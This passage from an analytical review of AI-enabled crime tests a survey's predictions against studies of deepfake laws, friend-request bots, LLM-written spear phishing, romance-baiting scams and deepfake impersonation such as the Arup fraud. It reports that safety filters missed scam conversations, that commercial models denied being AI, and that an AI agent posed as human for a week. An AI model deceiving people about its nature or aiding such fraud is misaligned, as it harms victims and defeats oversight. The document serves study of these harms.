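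Lawmakers took some time to respond. Velasco noted in *Cybercrime and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that the committee overseeing Europe's main treaty against child sexual abuse had not yet fully explored how the treaty applied to AI. It has been a crime in England since January 2024 to share an intimate deepfake without the subject's consent, and a 2025 Act extended the offence to creating or requesting one. The American Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a federal crime to publish such images and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

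The European Union has also banned AI "nudification" apps, which make a clothed person appear naked, and AI-generated child abuse material. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (European Commission, 2026). Regulating the tools can take effect before there is a victim, while rules about publication usually help only after the image is out.

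Sexual deepfakes and AI-generated abuse images are documented crimes, and AI was essential to them, though not in every case. Skilled editors could already fake photographs without AI, and the Massachusetts man also used conventional editing. But few people could have faked a convincing video by hand, and many of those who asked Grok for an image would probably never have learned to edit one.

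## Theft, fraud, forgery and impersonation

King and colleagues describe AI-supported bank fraud in two phases. A criminal first gathers personal data about a victim, then uses it to forge an identity that persuades a bank to make a payment. They found that AI might help with the first phase through bots that befriend people on social networks, bots that build rapport in conversation, and automated spear phishing (fraudulent messages tailored to each recipient). For the second phase, they looked mainly at synthetic voices.

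### Bots that make friends

People who accept a friend request usually let the new friend see things that strangers cannot, such as a telephone number or relationship history. The survey reports that bots seeking this access "exploited" 30–40% of users in general and 60% of users who shared a mutual friend with the bot, and that LinkedIn users accepted 56% of requests from bots with cloned identities.

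The first and last figures come from *All Your Contacts Are Belong to Us* by Bilge, Strufe and colleagues (2009). With the permission of five Facebook users, they copied each user's name and picture to a new account and sent friend requests to all of that user's contacts, 705 people in total. Over 60% accepted each clone's request, and in one case 90% did, even though they were already friends with the real person. The same people also received requests from five invented strangers. Fewer than 30% accepted the request from each of four strangers, and 40% accepted the one from the fifth, whose photograph showed a good-looking woman. The survey's range of 30–40% is therefore too high for a typical stranger.

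"Exploited" is also a strong word for accepting a request, although the new friends were easy to exploit further. When Bilge and colleagues sent them a suspicious-looking link, about half clicked on it, and the rate was similar for clones and invented strangers.

The LinkedIn figure comes from a smaller test, in which the program copied five people from XING, another business network, and had 44 of 78 requests (56%) accepted. King and his co-authors cite this work as showing that cloning someone across sites deceives people more effectively than cloning within one site. Bilge and colleagues expected this, because a clone on a new site has no visible original. But the acceptance rate on LinkedIn was lower than the rate for any of the Facebook clones. The two sites have different users, so this doesn't prove the opposite, but it doesn't support the survey's claim.

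The cloning program barely used AI. It ran on scripts and fixed rules, such as a points score for deciding whether two profiles belonged to the same person. Its most advanced part was off-the-shelf text recognition, which it used to get past CAPTCHAs. It did not learn from its results or hold conversations. Bilge and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment in which the researchers Hamiel and Moyer made a fake LinkedIn profile of a security expert by hand. Many people sent it friend requests, including a member of the expert's immediate family.

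The survey's 60% figure refers to an experiment by Boshmaf and colleagues, who ran a network of bots on Facebook for eight weeks. *Design and analysis of a social botnet* reports a success rate of up to 80%. The 102 fake profiles first sent friend requests to random people, who accepted 19% of them. The bots then approached friends of those who had accepted, and the rate rose to 55% on average. It was highest among people who had many friends in common with the bot. The bots could see the email addresses of 72% of their new friends, compared with 2% before. These bots were also simple. They followed preset commands and posted random quotations from a website. Both experiments show that people are careless about friend requests, and a criminal could exploit this carelessness without AI.

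### Automated spear phishing

King and colleagues wrote that targeted phishing is four times as successful as a generic approach. Their source was *Social Phishing* (Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues, 2005), which describes an experiment on students at Indiana University. The researchers collected public information about who was friends with whom, then sent students an email that seemed to come from a friend and led to a website asking for their university password. Of 487 students, 349 (72%) entered a valid password. In a control group of 94, who got the same message from an unknown person with a university address, 15 (16%) did.

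The ratio is about 4.5, so the survey reported it fairly. But the researchers changed only the apparent sender, so they measured how much people trust a friend's name, not whether a message written for one reader works better than a standard one. They also needed only ordinary software for collecting web pages, not AI. They mention a study at the West Point military academy in which 80% of 400 cadets followed a link from a fictitious colonel, so a sender with authority can succeed without knowing anything about the recipient.

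The survey's main evidence that AI could tailor messages to their targets was a 2016 experiment by two security researchers, Seymour and Tully, in *Weaponizing data science for social engineering*. Their program picked out Twitter users who seemed likely to respond or valuable to an attacker. It found a topic in each person's recent posts, used a neural network to write a short message about it with a link, and posted the message when the person was usually active. The links were harmless and led to Google's home page.

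Seymour and Tully sent 90 of these messages and reported a success rate between 30% and 66%. Their later paper, *Generative Models for Spear Phishing Posts on Social Media* (2018), explains the wide range. Every link had received a visit, but automated crawlers also follow links. They were fairly sure that 30% of the visits came from people using Twitter, and they judged from the visitors' countries that another 36% probably came from people. They cited rates of 5–14% for bulk phishing and 45% for spear phishing by hand. The program's success rate was clearly higher than the bulk rate, but the rate for spear phishing by hand is in the middle of the program's range.

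Seymour and Tully also compared their program with one person over two hours. The program sent 819 messages and got at most 275 clicks, while the person sent 129 and got at most 49. They concluded that their program outperformed humans. It did get more clicks in total, but the person did slightly better per message, with 38% against 34%. The person used ready-made messages aimed at a group of users, so the test didn't compare the program with a human who had studied each target.

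Neither test included a group that received untailored messages from the same accounts, so it is unclear how much the tailoring helped. Twitter may also have helped, since people there were used to shortened links and broken English. Seymour and Tully counted only clicks, so they did not learn how many people would have gone on to give away a password, as the Indiana students did.

Language models have since made it possible for scammers with poor English to write fluent phishing emails. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) describes a trial with 101 people in four groups. The researchers' tool gathered information about each target, built a profile and wrote the email. The table shows how many people clicked on the link.

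| Type of email | Clicked |
|---|---|
| Generic phishing | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Fully automated AI | 54% |
| AI with human help | 56% |

The groups averaged about 25 people, so each of the higher figures could easily be off by nearly 20 percentage points, and the trial cannot show that AI and experts are exactly equal. However, a 2024 study described in *Network Intrusion Detection* (2025), a survey of computer security research, had a similar result. AI-written phishing emails that seemed to come from inside an organisation worked as well as emails by communications professionals.

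The tailored emails in the trial did about 4.5 times as well as the generic ones, whether a person or a program wrote them. AI saved labour, because an expert has to research each target, whereas a program can repeat the work for thousands of people at little extra cost. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), which used Instagram posts from 200 people, suggests that ten posts per person are enough for highly personal emails. The researchers assessed how suspicious the emails looked but did not count clicks, so it remains unclear how many people would have fallen for them. Open-source models could write these emails as well as commercial ones, so a company cannot stop the practice just by closing a criminal's account.

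AI can also help detect phishing. In the 2024 trial, the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified well over 90% of phishing emails with few false alarms, and caught several that people had thought harmless.

### Manipulating someone over weeks

King and colleagues were more doubtful that a bot could win one person's trust and manipulate them over a long period. They wrote that "scepticism is justified" because conversational AI was still too limited. They expected criminals to use many bots to find susceptible people. A human would then take over, perhaps with a bot's help, and move the conversation to private messages.

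Romance-baiting scams are a good test of this forecast. A scammer builds a romance or friendship with a victim over weeks or months, then steers the victim towards a fake cryptocurrency investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. Most of the 115 low-level scammers they interviewed were survivors of human trafficking. The other insiders included managers, money launderers and AI specialists.

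The insiders described a division of labour much like the one in the survey. Junior workers contact many people, drop the unpromising ones and move the rest to encrypted apps. They spend weeks gaining a victim's trust, then pass the victim to senior staff who extract the money. But humans, many of them coerced, have been doing the work that King and colleagues expected bots to do. These workers follow scripts so closely that one trafficking victim from Malaysia described the job as copying and pasting.

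Gressel and colleagues report that scam organisations already use language models widely, including for translation, and that some use deepfakes in occasional video calls. They estimate that 87% of scam labour is routine conversation that software could take over. The figure comes from one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, so it may not hold elsewhere. The syndicates may also choose not to automate fully. Software would leave less for the police to raid than a compound full of captive workers, but the present system is very profitable and its managers may see no reason to change it.

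To test whether a language model could gain people's trust, the researchers had 22 people exchange messages for a week with two partners, both described as human, though one was an AI agent. The AI kept up the pretence all week. Participants trusted it more than the human partner and complied with 46% of its requests, compared with 18% of the human's. This is strong evidence against the survey's scepticism about AI's ability to converse.

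The study is weaker evidence about fraud. It lasted a week, which is short compared with a real scam, and its sample of 22 people was small. Nobody tested whether the AI could persuade a victim to hand over savings, which is a job for experienced staff in real scams. A gang could still use software to build the relationship and have its best people ask for the money, roughly as King and his co-authors predicted.

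Safeguards did little to prevent this. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-baiting conversations through three popular safety filters, which flagged none of them. Most of the messages are friendly and supportive, so a filter that looks for harmful language has nothing to detect. Commercial models also denied being AI when the researchers asked them directly. King and colleagues had worried about how to monitor bots that post in public, but these conversations are private and look harmless even to someone who reads them.

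### Forged voices, faces and documents

In the second phase of the bank fraud that King and colleagues describe, the criminal pretends to be the customer. They relied on an article by Oliver Bendel about VoCo, Adobe's voice-editing software, which could reproduce a person's way of speaking from a 20-minute recording. Bendel warned that a criminal with a copy of a customer's voice could call the bank to obtain sensitive information or make transactions, and defeat security systems that recognise people by their voices. King and colleagues add that most credit card fraud already happens remotely, so the criminal needs only the card details and perhaps a convincing voice.

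Adobe watermarked the audio its software produced so that investigators could identify it as synthetic. King and colleagues noted that other developers can build similar software without a watermark. A watermark also helps only if someone checks for it, and a person answering an urgent phone call is unlikely to.

The survey describes fraud that gets past a bank's voice check, but in the best-known cases criminals deceived people at a company. In 2019 fraudsters used a cloned voice to obtain money from a UK energy firm, and in 2024 the engineering company Arup lost about $25 million to a fraud that used deepfakes in a video call. An employee who can authorise payments can be an easier target than a bank's security system, and a company's payments are much larger than those of most bank customers.

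AI probably mattered more in the Arup case than in the 2019 call. Impostors have long used the telephone, and a good mimic might have managed that call without AI, particularly over a poor line. Passing for someone's colleague on video is much harder without software. A fraudster could have emailed instead, but an email gives the recipient less reason to believe the sender is genuine.

Prosecutors have also brought cases over identity documents made with AI. These cases are closer to the survey's original idea, because a forged document can help a criminal open an account or pose as an existing customer. Forgers made false documents long before AI, and anyone with image-editing skills can alter a photograph of a genuine one, but AI makes the work faster and lets less skilled people do it.

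### How much AI adds to old methods

Corporate fraud is one of two other examples in the survey that barely involve criminals using AI. Executives who know how detection software works can change their methods to avoid it, without needing any AI of their own. King and colleagues admit that this is less a specific AI crime than a warning against relying too much on AI to catch fraud.

The survey also covers theft in online games, where players pay real money for virtual goods, in some cases over $1,000 for one item. It cites a sample of 613 prosecutions in Taiwan from 2002, in which thieves used compromised login details 147 times and stolen identities 52 times. None of the cases is shown to have involved AI. King and his co-authors cite them because bots could steal in the same way on a larger scale, but they leave open whether any would.

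In their discussion of fraud, King and colleagues assume that the criminal supplies any AI involved. A thief could instead hijack an AI tool that a company had given access to valuable systems. AI would be essential to such a theft if the thief had no other way in, and replaceable otherwise. The survey's closest example is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which King and colleagues discuss only as a case of harassment.

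Researchers cannot easily tell from official loss figures how much AI adds to fraud. The FBI's annual internet crime report, for example, relies on complaints from the public. Victims may never learn that a voice was cloned, or may blame AI for the work of an ordinary impostor. Even an accurate count of frauds that involved AI would include many that would have happened without it.

On the outcome scale, fraudulent messaging with AI is rated "documented with AI replaceable", because scam organisations use language models for work that people also do by hand. The evidence that a program can run a tailored phishing campaign from start to finish comes from experiments, but it is convincing, and cost gives criminals a strong reason to adopt the method. For long-term manipulation, scammers' use of AI to help build relationships is also "documented with AI replaceable", but a bot that gains someone's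 trust over many days without human help has been shown only in experiments.

The Arup case is a documented example of video impersonation in which AI was essential. Voice impersonation with AI is also documented, but the 2019 fraud could arguably have been carried out without it. AI has also been used to forge identity documents, which could have been forged by other means.
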